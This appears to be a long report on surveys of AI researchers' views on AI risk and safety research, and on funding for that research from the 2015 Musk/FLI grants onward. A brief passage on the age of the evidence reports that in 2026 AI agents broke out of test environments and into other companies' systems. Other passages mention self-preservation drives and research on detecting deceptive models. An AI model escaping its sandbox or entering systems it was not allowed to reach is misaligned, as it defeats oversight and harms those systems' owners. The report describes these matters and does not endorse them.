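O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The survey answers are consistent with this but don't establish it, because someone who worries about malicious use may be thinking of fake reviews or of an engineered virus. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 73% of respondents said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

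The two surveys' findings are more similar than their headlines suggest. Grace and colleagues also asked about 11 harmful scenarios. False information ranked first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh.

### How 70% and 3% can both be true

In one survey, 70% of researchers wanted safety research to have more priority, and in another, about 3% worried most about existential risk. These findings are compatible, because a researcher can want more priority for safety research without existential risk being their main worry.

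A speech recognition researcher might worry most that criminals will clone people's voices to defraud their relatives, and think that research on preventing this gets too little money. She would tell AI Impacts that society should prioritise safety research more. If the UCL team asked for her greatest worry, they would file her answer under fraud or malicious use.

Part of the explanation is that AI Impacts asked a relative question. If a researcher believes that 2% of AI research spending goes to safety and that 4% would be about right, she would answer "more", even though she wants 96% of the money to go elsewhere. The UCL team asked respondents for their single greatest worry, so anyone who ranked extinction second would usually not have mentioned it.

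The definitions matter at least as much. AI Impacts counted research on interpretability, verification and public policy as safety research. Someone worried about bias, unreliable systems or models nobody can explain could want more of that research without thinking about extinction. The UCL category for existential risk covers only the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.

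The two results are also arithmetically consistent. Suppose 100 researchers answer both questions, and the three who name existential risk and the four who name alignment and control all want more safety research. For the total to reach 70, 63 of the other 93, or about two in three, must want it too. That is quite plausible, because many of the 93 worry about misuse, misinformation or bias, which safety research in the broad sense might reduce.

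The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A researcher could agree with that estimate and still worry more about misinformation, which is less severe but already doing harm.

The 70% figure is therefore good evidence that researchers consider safety, broadly defined, a legitimate subject that deserves higher priority than it gets. It isn't evidence that they fear extinction, and the UCL answers suggest that most of them have other reasons for supporting safety research. Neither survey measures how much money they would move from their own fields to safety.

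### The dispute over framing

Critics have concentrated on the AI Impacts questions about extinction. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence). Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Three further questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power had medians of 5% or 10%.

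Newspapers reported in January 2024 that surveyed researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from people who had received the survey. Thomas Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected to having to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. He doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and wanted funders to pay for research that would. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the survey and later regretted it, because the questions about extinction did not specify how it would happen.

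O'Donovan and colleagues also criticised the survey, arguing that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hid how uncertain and divided the researchers were. They described AI Impacts as focused on existential risk. Some of its funding has come from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they will do the most good and has increasingly concentrated on AI.

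Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She accepted that the forecasts are unreliable, but argued that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the common claim that nobody in AI worried about extinction. She saw little reason to please the funders, because money for such surveys was easy to find and much of it went on paying respondents to reduce bias. She also pointed out that everyone who finished the survey had answered two differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as extinction, and that the medians barely varied.

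Grace's own results give the critics some support. Respondents in 2023 put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task better than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The forecasts are 69 years apart even though the two events are nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. If small changes of wording can shift forecasts this much, readers can't treat the 5% figure as a measurement of the risk. It does show that thousands of researchers were unwilling to call the risk negligible, which is the more modest claim Grace makes in the *FAQ*.

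The wording of the UCL question also affects its results. It presupposes that the respondent has a worry, and because respondents name only one, each concern on a long list will always appear to be held by a small minority. Risks that people consider serious but not the most serious nearly disappear.

Most of these criticisms don't affect the 70% figure, because the question about priorities did not require respondents to assume anything about future machines. The question's weakness is that respondents could favor more safety research without choosing less of anything else. Most people would probably also want more research on cancer, clean energy and earthquakes. A better question would ask researchers to divide a fixed budget among subjects, but none of these surveys appears to have done this for safety.

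The examples given to respondents are less of a problem than they seem, because adding another made no significant difference. In 2023, half of the people who answered the question about priorities also saw a fifth example, on finding and reducing bias in AI models, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other half. But nobody tested a version that mentioned only existential risk, which would have shown how much of the support extends to the narrow definition.

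### Who answered and who did not

Most of the people invited to these surveys never replied, and they may think differently from those who did.

| | Grace and colleagues, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 20,066 (18,459 with working addresses) | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Opened or started | 3,270 | 7,595 |
| Finished | 2,650 | 5,318 |
| Included in the results | 2,778 | 4,260 |

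O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% completed it, and the team analysed answers from the 4.3% who completed it and ticked the consent box. In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts compares a 4% response rate for UCL with 15% for its own survey. This is slightly unfair, because the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. If only people who finished are counted, AI Impacts still had a much higher rate, at about 14% compared with 5% for UCL.

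A response rate of 15% still leaves a lot of room for error. If 70% of respondents wanted more priority for safety research, supporters would be a minority of everyone invited if fewer than about 46% of non-respondents agreed. Non-respondents would have to be about 24 points less favourable, which would be a large difference, but nobody can rule it out from the answers alone.

AI Impacts tried to keep respondents from differing from non-respondents, and checked whether they did. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few left in protest. Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and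 women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply. She was right about junior researchers, but their higher response rate seems to have made little difference to the results. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% overall. Mitchell also told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. This could matter more, because researchers at those conferences might have different priorities.

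Grace thinks safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but that there are too few of them to change the results much. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had thought little or very little about it still gave a median of 5% for extinction or something similar. This is her strongest evidence, but it concerns the extinction question, and she does not report the same check for the 70%. She also knew of a few researchers who had avoided the survey because of their opinions, as Dietterich did.

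The UCL team did less to deal with the problem. They offered no payment and do not report comparing respondents with people who did not reply. They assumed that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply, and noted that the survey was available only in English. Since 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, they too had few responses from company researchers.

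### Whether doubters know the arguments

Some safety researchers suspect that their colleagues are sceptical because they have not read the arguments. Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge, tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed about 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the people he invited had published at NeurIPS. He also invited PhD students, some of his LinkedIn connections, and participants in his own fellowship programme. The fellowship participants made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

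Field asked how well people knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that certain intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, help an AI system whatever its final goal is. Russell used this idea in arguing against LeCun.

Only 21% of respondents in Field's survey knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. His abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it, leaving out those who had only heard of the term or knew a little about it. In total, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Even so, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

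Respondents who knew more AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

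The survey can't show that knowing about AI safety makes researchers more worried, because worried people have more reason to read about safety and the worry may have come first. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, who know the terms from their work and chose that work partly because they were worried. In a group of 111, a handful of such people can produce much of the correlation. The percentages also rest on very few answers, since 15% of the people familiar with scalable oversight is about four people. Across the whole sample, knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated.

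Field included one experiment that could have shown cause and effect. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the same statements before and after. One text was by Russell, and another was an ordinary news story that did not mention extinction. People's opinions barely changed, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people continued past this stage, so he could have missed a modest effect, and a few minutes' reading is a weak test. But the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if somebody explained the arguments to them.

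His survey is more useful as evidence that researchers considered safety work legitimate. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. However, 43% thought that people generally overstated those risks. If all respondents rated both statements about risk, at least a fifth must have thought that the risks were overstated and that researchers should still be concerned about them.

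### Smaller and more specialised polls

AAAI's poll for its 2025 report, which received 475 responses, produced a similar result on AGI. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose AGI. The wording probably raised the first figure, since few people would oppose an acceptable balance. 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, which may explain why many of them saw no need to hurry towards it.

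A 2022 survey asked natural language processing researchers whether decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. It did not ask them for a probability. According to Grace and colleagues, 36% of 327 respondents agreed and 64% disagreed. The people who replied were only about 5% of those the organisers hoped to reach. Still, more than a third is a large share for such a severe outcome, and these researchers worked in the field that produced ChatGPT a few months later.

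Researchers who see serious risks in AI are often also enthusiastic about it. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. In the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI at least balanced the risks. Such researchers would have little reason to sign a letter calling for a halt, but might well support safety research.

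### How old the evidence is

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked a broad sample of AI researchers how much priority safety research should have. The most recent answers to that question are from October 2023, and the UCL survey's answers about respondents' greatest worries are from the summer of 2024. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025 and do not seem to have appeared since.

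All these answers came before the incidents of 2026, when AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and before much of AI's recent progress. In 2023, respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but it has already solved several such problems. Researchers may have become more worried since then, or more confident that people can cope, but no survey shows which.

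The more recent surveys have asked selected experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and can revise their answers. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures.

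That figure is not comparable with the 5% from AI Impacts. Saeri and colleagues counted either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, a threshold far below human extinction. Their participants were also experts in particular AI risks, who may have chosen the subject because it worried them.

Even this group did not agree on what to worry about. Each expert could name three main concerns from 24 risks, so if they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have named each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common concern, but only 26.8% of the experts named them. Concentration of power was next at 23.5%, and 21.6% named AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the category closest to what safety researchers study. As in the UCL survey, misuse by people ranked first and no single danger dominated.

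Other recent panels had narrower purposes. In 2025, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of safety and security research for *Expert Survey* and favoured early warning and monitoring of AI risks. Their ratings can help a funder choose between projects but provide little evidence of whether the rest of the field wants the money spent on safety. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) surveyed 350 experts in 2026, mainly about governance. One of their top concerns was that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

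Experts have not been good at predicting how fast AI will improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the problem set.

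## The $10 million donation of 2015 and how the field received it

Musk announced his gift on 15 January 2015, four days after the letter from Puerto Rico became public, citing the letter's signatories as his reason. He already knew the arguments, since he had attended the conference, and CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, counted him among its advisers. Business Insider reported that, in a video about the gift, he said AI safety probably needed "a much larger amount of money" than he was giving.

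Dietterich agreed. The Hartford Business Journal quoted him as saying that the gift would "provide the impetus to jump-start research on AI safety". According to a reprint of the announcement, he added that the questions "deserve much more funding than even this donation will provide". He seems to have expected Musk's money to start the research and larger funders to sustain it.

### The call for proposals

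The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited proposals the same month, and its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* reproduces the call. FLI offered about $6 million to universities and non-profits for projects of up to three years. It expected roughly half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to law, ethics, economics and education. Project grants would range from about $100,000 to $500,000, while a new policy centre could get up to $2 million.

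Applicants had to aim to make AI more robust or beneficial, rather than pursue "the standard goal of making AI more capable". FLI gave priority to work that would still matter if AI came to far exceed its current abilities. That work could include near-term problems if solving them was likely to be a first step toward longer-term solutions, so a researcher who thought superintelligence was unrealistic could still apply with a project on self-driving cars.

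FLI also told applicants that a good proposal for this programme would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation (NSF), DARPA or a company. Daniel Dewey, who helped to run the programme, explained to Fortune (2015) that much existing AI research aimed to improve performance. Advertising the subject as something the normal funders would reject made it hard to show that it was normal science, so FLI copied those funders' procedures. Applicants sent a short summary by 1 March, and those who passed this stage sent proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these in confidence, and a panel made the final choices in late June.

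Open Philanthropy followed the process closely and added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the eventual total, because it thought the panel would otherwise have to turn down good proposals. Part of the problem was that FLI had to pay out Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. If the panel had spent half of the first year's money on one-year projects, $1 million would have gone unused in each of the next two years, and FLI could have awarded only $4 million of the $6 million. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for short projects without leaving later funds unused, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their work over a longer period.

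Open Philanthropy also had some influence on which proposals were chosen. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) records that Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four eventually won grants.

Some applicants complained that they were unsure which research qualified, or whether they were supposed to negotiate with their universities over FLI's 15% limit on overheads, the share of a grant that pays for administration and buildings. FLI also advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although its call for proposals had given that figure as roughly the minimum. For a well-funded laboratory, a 15-page proposal was a lot of work for so little money. Some applicants from leading institutions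 with strong proposals dropped out between the rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the winners included so little deep learning, which has since dominated the field.

### How far the money went

On 1 July, after what Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, called a "grueling expert review", FLI named 37 winning teams. Nearly 300 had applied, so about 12% succeeded. (Competition has since become tougher: Britain's AI Security Institute received over 800 applications for the 60 grants in the first round of its Alignment Project.)

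FLI planned to give the 37 teams about $7 million in total. This includes $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy, which the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes as the programme's largest grant. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* also lists four grants for conferences and education. The other 32 grants are for research projects.

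| Type of grant | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | about $5.05 million | about $158,000 |
| Oxford-Cambridge centre | 1 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | about $112,000 |
| All grants | 37 | about $7 million | about $189,000 |

Over three years, the grants average about $63,000 per team per year, but the centre's grant raises that figure considerably. The average research project would have had about $53,000 a year. Open Philanthropy was surprised at how cheap many of the projects were, and noted that $60,000 a year was less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost.

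The grants varied a good deal in size. Stuart Russell received $342,727 to study how machines could learn what people want by watching them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. AI Impacts, which would run its first survey of AI researchers the following year, received $49,310. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that this grant and a smaller one from Oxford would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

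### Unknown objects, superintelligence and trading bots

Dietterich received $200,000 for a project on what he called "unknown unknowns". Early AI programs worked in settings such as chess, where everything is known. From the 1980s researchers used probabilities to handle known uncertainties, such as whether a patient has one disease or another. Dietterich wanted systems that behave cautiously when they meet something their designers never thought of.

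An image classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object will normally assign any image to one of them. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), a page that FLI later extended, reports that in the first year Dietterich's team showed existing algorithms objects from new categories. As the team gave one algorithm more training data, it became more confident that the new objects belonged to the old categories. A neural network trained on ordinary photographs made a similar mistake with pictures from a computer game.

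Dietterich's team gave each object an anomaly score and raised an alarm when the score passed a threshold. A self-driving car might then slow down and pull over. It is hard to choose a threshold that catches, say, 99% of unfamiliar objects when nobody has a labelled collection of them. The team showed that an unlabelled sample from the real world is enough, provided someone can estimate what fraction of it is unfamiliar.

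Suppose a sample contains 10,000 objects, of which about 1,000 are unfamiliar. The engineers try a threshold and find that 5% of the familiar objects in their training data trigger the alarm. They can therefore expect about 450 false alarms from the 9,000 familiar objects in the sample. If 1,440 objects trigger it, about 990 of them must be unfamiliar, which is 99% of the unfamiliar objects. If the engineers overestimate the number of unfamiliar objects, they will choose a more cautious threshold, and the guarantee still holds.

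Dietterich's team presented this result at ICML in 2018, and Kumar called it the first method with a theoretical guarantee of this kind. The guarantee covers missed objects but not false alarms, so a car could satisfy it and still pull over for harmless objects such as drifting newspapers. It also holds only if the sample is representative of what the car will encounter. Still, the result was an advance on a problem that matters for cars and for much more capable systems.

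Benja Fallenstein of MIRI focused on future systems that would surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Nobody could build one, so Fallenstein proposed studying simplified mathematical models, including one of an agent with no incentive to stop its programmers from correcting its goals. Fallenstein compared this to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation of 1903, which helped people think about spaceflight long before they could attempt it. The panel also funded Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, who was sceptical of such methods. He wrote that mathematical proofs about self-improving machines needed such unrealistic assumptions that they ended up "not proving much at all". He wanted to put learning systems under pressure as they developed and see whether they kept to their constraints.

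Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan studied trading programs, which already dominated many financial markets and acted far faster than people could follow. He planned to simulate markets full of such programs, look for weaknesses that could cause a crash, and use the results to design better rules and monitoring. This would hardly count as AI safety research under the narrow definition, so FLI was evidently using a broader one.

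Bart Selman received a grant to predict whether AI could go far beyond human abilities, and how fast, a question his own panel had left open in 2009. He proposed to use computational complexity theory, and in October 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz pointed out that nobody had yet done this formally. Selman's summary also asserted a "general consensus" among AI researchers that human-level AI was one or two decades away, but there was no such consensus. Applicants to a fund for AI safety had an obvious reason to make powerful AI sound close. His technical abstract limited the claim to "a range of cognitive tasks", which is easier to defend.

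### The presidents' welcome

In July Dietterich issued a statement, reported by Etopia News, that was more official than his signature on the open letter. He said that AAAI existed partly to promote the responsible application of AI, and added, "Hence, we welcome the grants". He said that many of the winners were AAAI members and that their work reinforced the society's goals. He also encouraged "other organizations and funding agencies to join in the effort", but did not offer any of AAAI's own money.

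Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI, called the programme "much needed" and said that its emphasis on safe AI and its mix of disciplines filled a gap in international funding. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, a past president of AAAI, said only that she was glad of the chance to research how robots could be more transparent. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported that, after the awards, Veloso and Dietterich discussed the programme with Max Tegmark on American public radio.

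### Skynet and the robot uprising

The press was more excited. In January, Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* (2015) said that the research would stop computers from taking over once they realised they did not need people. (Skynet is the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.) The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*, but the article itself was more careful and said that FLI did not want to halt AI research. Even the Oxford Martin School, which housed one of the winning institutes, posted a story headlined *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

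A new *Terminator* film opened in the week of the awards. Tegmark said the danger of the *Terminator* scenario was not that it would happen but that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Musk had contributed to the drama in the press coverage. He had said in his video that it was not clear whether people could recover from some of the bad outcomes, and he announced the gift with the joke "It's all fun & games until someone loses an I".

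Dietterich objected to the assumptions in the press coverage as well as the headlines. In July he criticised a CNET article that had a sober headline about a group backed by Musk giving $7 million to explore AI risks. One of the assumptions he objected to was that greater capability would be the main cause of people losing control of AI, which is roughly what many of FLI's supporters believed.

### Whether the presidents were disinterested

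Dietterich, Rossi and Veloso had all just won grants when FLI published their praise. FLI identified them as winners, so readers could take this into account. But few people who have just received a grant will tell the funder that the programme was unnecessary, so their July comments are weak evidence that it was needed.

Dietterich's views are better evidence than that, because he held them before he had anything to gain. In 2014, before Musk's donation, he told GiveWell that grants would attract academics to safety. He made his January 2015 remarks more than six weeks before the first proposals were due, although he already knew about the open competition and might have been thinking of entering. In July he accepted FLI's money while publicly disputing the fear that had led Musk to give it.

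The grants were also small enough to make it less likely that the money determined what Dietterich and Veloso thought. Each received $200,000, or about $67,000 a year if their projects ran for the full three years. Both were senior professors who could apply for funding elsewhere.

Their applications are better evidence of their attitude to the field than anything they said. They had to describe their work as AI safety research, submit it to reviewers and put their names on a public list alongside Bostrom's and MIRI's. Michael Wooldridge and Vincent Conitzer did the same. Researchers who thought the subject disreputable are unlikely to have done this for a sum that might not cover one student. Few of them could have made this choice before 2015, since Open Philanthropy described the programme as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

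Rossi's claim about a gap was probably right, but the gap was smaller than she implied. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some winners would have found money elsewhere, though it doubted that most would have. The nearly 300 applications in a few weeks also indicate a shortage of funds, but academics often apply for whatever money is available, and some applicants may have cared more about the money than about safety.

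### What the grants produced

About 18 months after the projects began, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers, slightly more than one per team, and 87 workshops, including some that grant winners only took part in.

The grants probably did more to get the subject discussed. In February 2016, Dietterich spoke about making AI robust in his presidential address at AAAI's conference in Phoenix. He also spoke on related themes at the main machine learning conference, at White House workshops and at Nanjing University. That June, an ICML workshop on reliable machine learning, which the programme helped fund, covered attacks on training data and ways to make systems avoid risk. Dietterich thought a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions.

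An official at the NSF, a much larger funder than FLI, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell got wording similar to FLI's into one of the agency's calls for proposals. Dietterich had hoped in 2014 for this kind of interest. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had also influenced the official.

Open Philanthropy had mixed views of the 37 projects. It thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow, and another nine were promising enough that it might have funded them itself. Eight other grants had gone to people or organisations in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway. Of the about eight projects that would not have been funded without Open Philanthropy's contribution, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

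The evaluation was not independent. Much of it came from Dewey, who had moved from running FLI's programme to managing Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, and FLI's staff read it before publication. These ties make its criticisms more credible, because neither organisation had much to gain from them. Its judgements were also tentative, since Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth.

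The most serious criticism was that some researchers might describe their existing work as safety research and then carry on as before. For example, a scientist who already planned to improve image recognition in fog could add a paragraph about accidents and apply. The work might well be useful, but the grant would have changed only how it was described. The call for proposals was broad, which let sceptics of superintelligence apply but also made this relabelling easy. Open Philanthropy had become more worried about relabelling since 2015, but did not name the projects it had in mind, to avoid harming anyone's reputation.

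FLI also paid the longer grants in one-year instalments, which Open Philanthropy concluded made it harder for winners to plan their research and hire people. A professor who takes on a doctoral student for several years needs to know that the money will last. Dietterich's team wrote in its first-year report that its plans for the second year depended on whether the grant "is renewed".

### The rest of the money

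FLI had reserved $4 million of Musk's pledge for the areas that turned out to be most promising. It now says the first round totaled $6.5 million, not $7 million. If that total includes Open Philanthropy's contribution, about $5.3 million came from Musk, leaving about $4.7 million of his pledge.

Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a further $100,000, mainly to organise a new call for technical research on the risks of advanced AI. FLI made a second round of grants in 2018, but it is unclear how much of Musk's remaining money went into it. One of the new projects looked at what governments should know about AI systems when they decide how to regulate them. Another used evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread among competitors, to study a race to build powerful AI, aiming to find incentives that would stop the competitors from neglecting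 safety.

The second round of grants came three years after the first, so a team whose grant ended in 2016, such as AI Impacts, had to find another funder in the meantime.

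## Whether foundational safety research has found lasting funding

A grant of up to three years can pay for a project, but a research field needs people and equipment for much longer. For example, a professor who won $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for the three years from September 2015 would have needed other funding to keep a research group going after that.

### What happens when a three-year grant ends

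The professor first needs a doctoral student. FLI announced its winners in July 2015, after American departments had chosen their students for that autumn, so a new student would start in September 2016. A doctorate in computer science usually takes four to six years, so the student would finish between 2020 and 2022, two to four years after the grant ran out. The grant is also too small to fund a full doctorate. Open Philanthropy's comment on the 2015 grants implies that a student costs a little over $60,000 a year, or more than $300,000 over five years.

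In 2018 the professor therefore has a half-trained student and no money to support them. If the next funder is a company that wants better image recognition, the thesis will probably be about image recognition. A cautious professor would foresee this in 2015 and give the safety project to a student already halfway through a similar thesis. The relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy can thus be a sensible response to a short grant.

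A faculty post is a far longer commitment. A university usually decides after about six years whether to make an assistant professor permanent, and a permanent professor may stay for thirty. The university pays most of the salary, so it will hesitate to appoint a safety specialist unless it expects that person to keep winning grants. AAAI (2018) made this argument about interdisciplinary AI research in a submission to the US government. It praised several programmes at the National Science Foundation (NSF), but noted that "the impetus only lasts for a few years". It argued that professors would risk building a research programme only if they could expect continued long-term funding, and that this prospect would also encourage universities to create posts.

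The alternative is an endowment, which a university invests, spending perhaps 4% of it a year. Musk's $10 million would have produced about $400,000 a year indefinitely, enough for one professor and a couple of students. FLI chose to support 37 teams instead, which brought many more people into the subject, but nearly all of them had to look for new funding by 2018.

Computing budgets end most abruptly, because a group that rents processors by the hour loses them as soon as its grant runs out. Someone must also pay to repeat the group's earlier experiments, since a safety method that worked on a small neural network in 2015 may fail on a much larger one three years later.

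A group can survive all this if another funder takes over in time. Manifund, which lets selected individuals give away pots of donated money, describes one case in *Regranting in 2026*. In August 2023, four of these individuals gave a total of $143,000 to help start a research group called Timaeus, which grew and eventually merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million grant. Manifund picked this example as one of its best results, so it is not typical. Timaeus's success also depended on much larger funders being ready to follow, and in 2018 there were few besides Open Philanthropy.

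### Eleven years of one foundation

After contributing to FLI's first round, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) began making longer grants of its own. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2016 it gave about $5.6 million over five years to help Stuart Russell start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and in 2021 it added about $11 million for another five years. The two grants cover a decade, long enough for two successive groups of doctoral students.

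Coefficient Giving's funding commitments have since grown sharply. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, which includes training programmes for new researchers. It committed $351 million in 2025 and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

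MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for trainee grantmakers, puts the technical safety team's grants in 2025 at over $150 million, though not all of this went to foundational research. The largest grant does fund work on basic questions. It went to Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, which wants mathematical theory and careful experiments that would either justify more confidence in alignment or show why alignment is hard. Coefficient also approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medallist, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

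The individual grants are hardly longer than FLI's were. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three. According to *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient's call for governance projects typically offers $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The main difference from 2015 is that Coefficient renews its grants. Epoch's new funding is more than twice the total it received over four earlier years of support.

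Coefficient prefers to give large sums over short periods because it thinks AI may transform society within the next few years. On that view, money today is worth more to an organisation than money in two years' time, and a funder has little reason to endow a professorship. If the danger takes twenty years to develop, the field will still have few professors, though it will have several well-funded non-profits. Coefficient acknowledges the uncertainty, and most of its AI teams plan for a range of dates.

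Smaller foundations offer universities more conventional research grants. Ohio State's *Event Recap* lists a funding call from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offering $300,000 to $1 million for methods of detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models. Three Ohio State professors had already won $500,000 from the foundation for safety research, more than any of the FLI research projects mentioned above was awarded in 2015.

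### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field briefly had a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and that February his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, ten times Musk's donation. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

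In November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange did not have the money to pay them. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Researchers who had left a job or hired an assistant because of a promised grant had to find other funding within weeks. Those who had already received money could not be sure of keeping it, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover recent payments for its creditors. The Alignment Research Center decided to return $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from FTX entities in 2022, and in 2023 the administrators went to court to get the center's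 records.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost grants, but it also had less to spend. Meta's share price fell by almost two thirds in 2022, which reduced Moskovitz's fortune, and Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in this area while it reconsidered its standards. The cryptocurrency exchange and the social network lost value in the same year, though they must have looked like separate sources of money.

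Having several funders gives some protection. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit. By contrast, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient as its only funder for now, though Resolution plans to raise money elsewhere once it has results.

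### The National Science Foundation's two rounds

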